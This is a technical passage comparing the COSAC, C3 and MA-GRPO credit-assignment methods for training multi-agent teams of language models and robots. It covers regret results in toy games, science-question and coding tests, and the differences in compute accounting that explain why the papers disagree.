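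The main test is a one-round game in which each agent sees the earlier actions and picks one of four. The test varies how strongly the agents' contributions interact and how far each agent tends to copy the one before. The exact credits can be calculated because the reward function is known. With 16 agents, 16 runs per batch and an additive reward, the mean squared error of COSAC's credits was half that of C3's and a thirtieth of MA-GRPO's (this paper's name for MAGRPO).

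Better credits improved learning by much less. The next table gives average regret, or how far the team's reward fell short of the best possible reward during training. HA-GRPO adds HAPPO's importance ratios to MA-GRPO.

| Method | 2 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

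MA-GRPO did best with two agents, and COSAC overtook it as the team grew. One would expect this if individual credit mainly removes the noise from teammates. HA-GRPO got worse fastest, as expected from its growing product of ratios.

The indirect effect may have contributed little here. When the designers removed it, learning clearly suffered only at settings of 10 and 20, where agents copied their predecessors very strongly. The games in the table used settings from 0 to 2.

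A second game tests the additive model where it should fail. Two agents pick numbers in turn, and the team receives +1 if both are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. In this XOR pattern, neither number is good or bad by itself. COSAC's regret was 0.144 with the additive model, worse than MA-GRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084.

The extra terms raised COSAC's regret from 0.160 to 0.183 when the reward really was a sum, because the regression had more to estimate from the same data. The regression needs 16 pair terms for two agents with four actions each, and 720 for ten such agents. The designer has to guess which interactions matter before seeing the results.

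### COSAC's results with language models

In the first language-model test, four small models answered a science question in turn, and each saw the earlier answers. In one run the correct answer was A, and the models chose A, D, D and A. MA-GRPO gave all four a score of −0.016. COSAC gave +0.040 and +0.138 to the two that were right and −0.109 to each of the two that were wrong.

When the reward required the team to agree on the right answer, COSAC's regret was 17% below MA-GRPO's. When the reward was the share of agents that were right, the two were close, and MA-GRPO finished slightly higher. The test used ten questions, with a separate training run for each, and measured how fast the teams improved on the question they were training on, not whether they became better at science questions in general.

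The second test trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser to write short programs, rewarding them only for how the final program did on unit tests. Since free text has no fixed list of actions, COSAC sorted each agent's messages into up to eight groups of similar texts and treated the groups as actions. It also included pair terms.

COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MA-GRPO's over ten tasks, but one task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the mean gain. On that task, MA-GRPO averaged 0.305 during training and COSAC averaged 0.964. COSAC won four of the ten tasks, lost four and tied two. In 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, both methods ended with the same reward.

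COSAC also used four times MA-GRPO's learning rate, because its credits were about a quarter as large. The science runs used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels differences in gradient scale. If the coding runs also used it, COSAC took larger steps than MA-GRPO, which could account for part of its faster learning.

In two simulated assembly tasks with five robots, COSAC also learned faster than MA-GRPO. Its final reward was not always higher.

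### Why C3 looks strong in one paper and weak in the other

C3 trained better teams than MAGRPO in experiments by C3's inventors. In the COSAC experiments that report learning results for both methods, C3 trained worse teams, even though its credits were more accurate in the test with 16 agents. Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counts as resource use.

Chen and colleagues gave every method eight rewards per question. With two agents, C3 can use each reward twice, since an answer's reward helps to evaluate both the answer and the plan before it. Checking a mathematical answer against the key takes almost no compute, while generating text takes a lot, and C3 generated less text than the other methods.

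The *COSAC* experiments also gave each method the same number of rewards, but their version of C3 used separate reruns for each agent. In the XOR game, it completed 12 rounds of training while the other methods completed 60. In the science test, it had only two full runs of the team per update, compared with eight for the others. Longer chains make this worse, because a full tree like the one in C3's own experiments, with two alternatives per agent, would need 1,024 rewards for ten agents.

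Counting only rewards also leaves out COSAC's largest use of compute, which is generating continuations. On the published settings for the science test, these add about 190 messages per update to the 32 in the original runs, whereas C3 writes roughly 28 messages in total. COSAC then scores the continuations with its fitted model, although checking the real answers would only require comparing a few letters. When rewards are that easy to compute, real ones are the better choice because they remove the model's bias with almost no extra computation.

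COSAC makes more sense when each reward takes a lot of time or computation to obtain, as with a robot trial or a long evaluation by another model. C3 makes more sense when the team has few agents, its record is complete and its results are easy to check. Neither paper compares the methods under a budget that counts both generated text and rewards.
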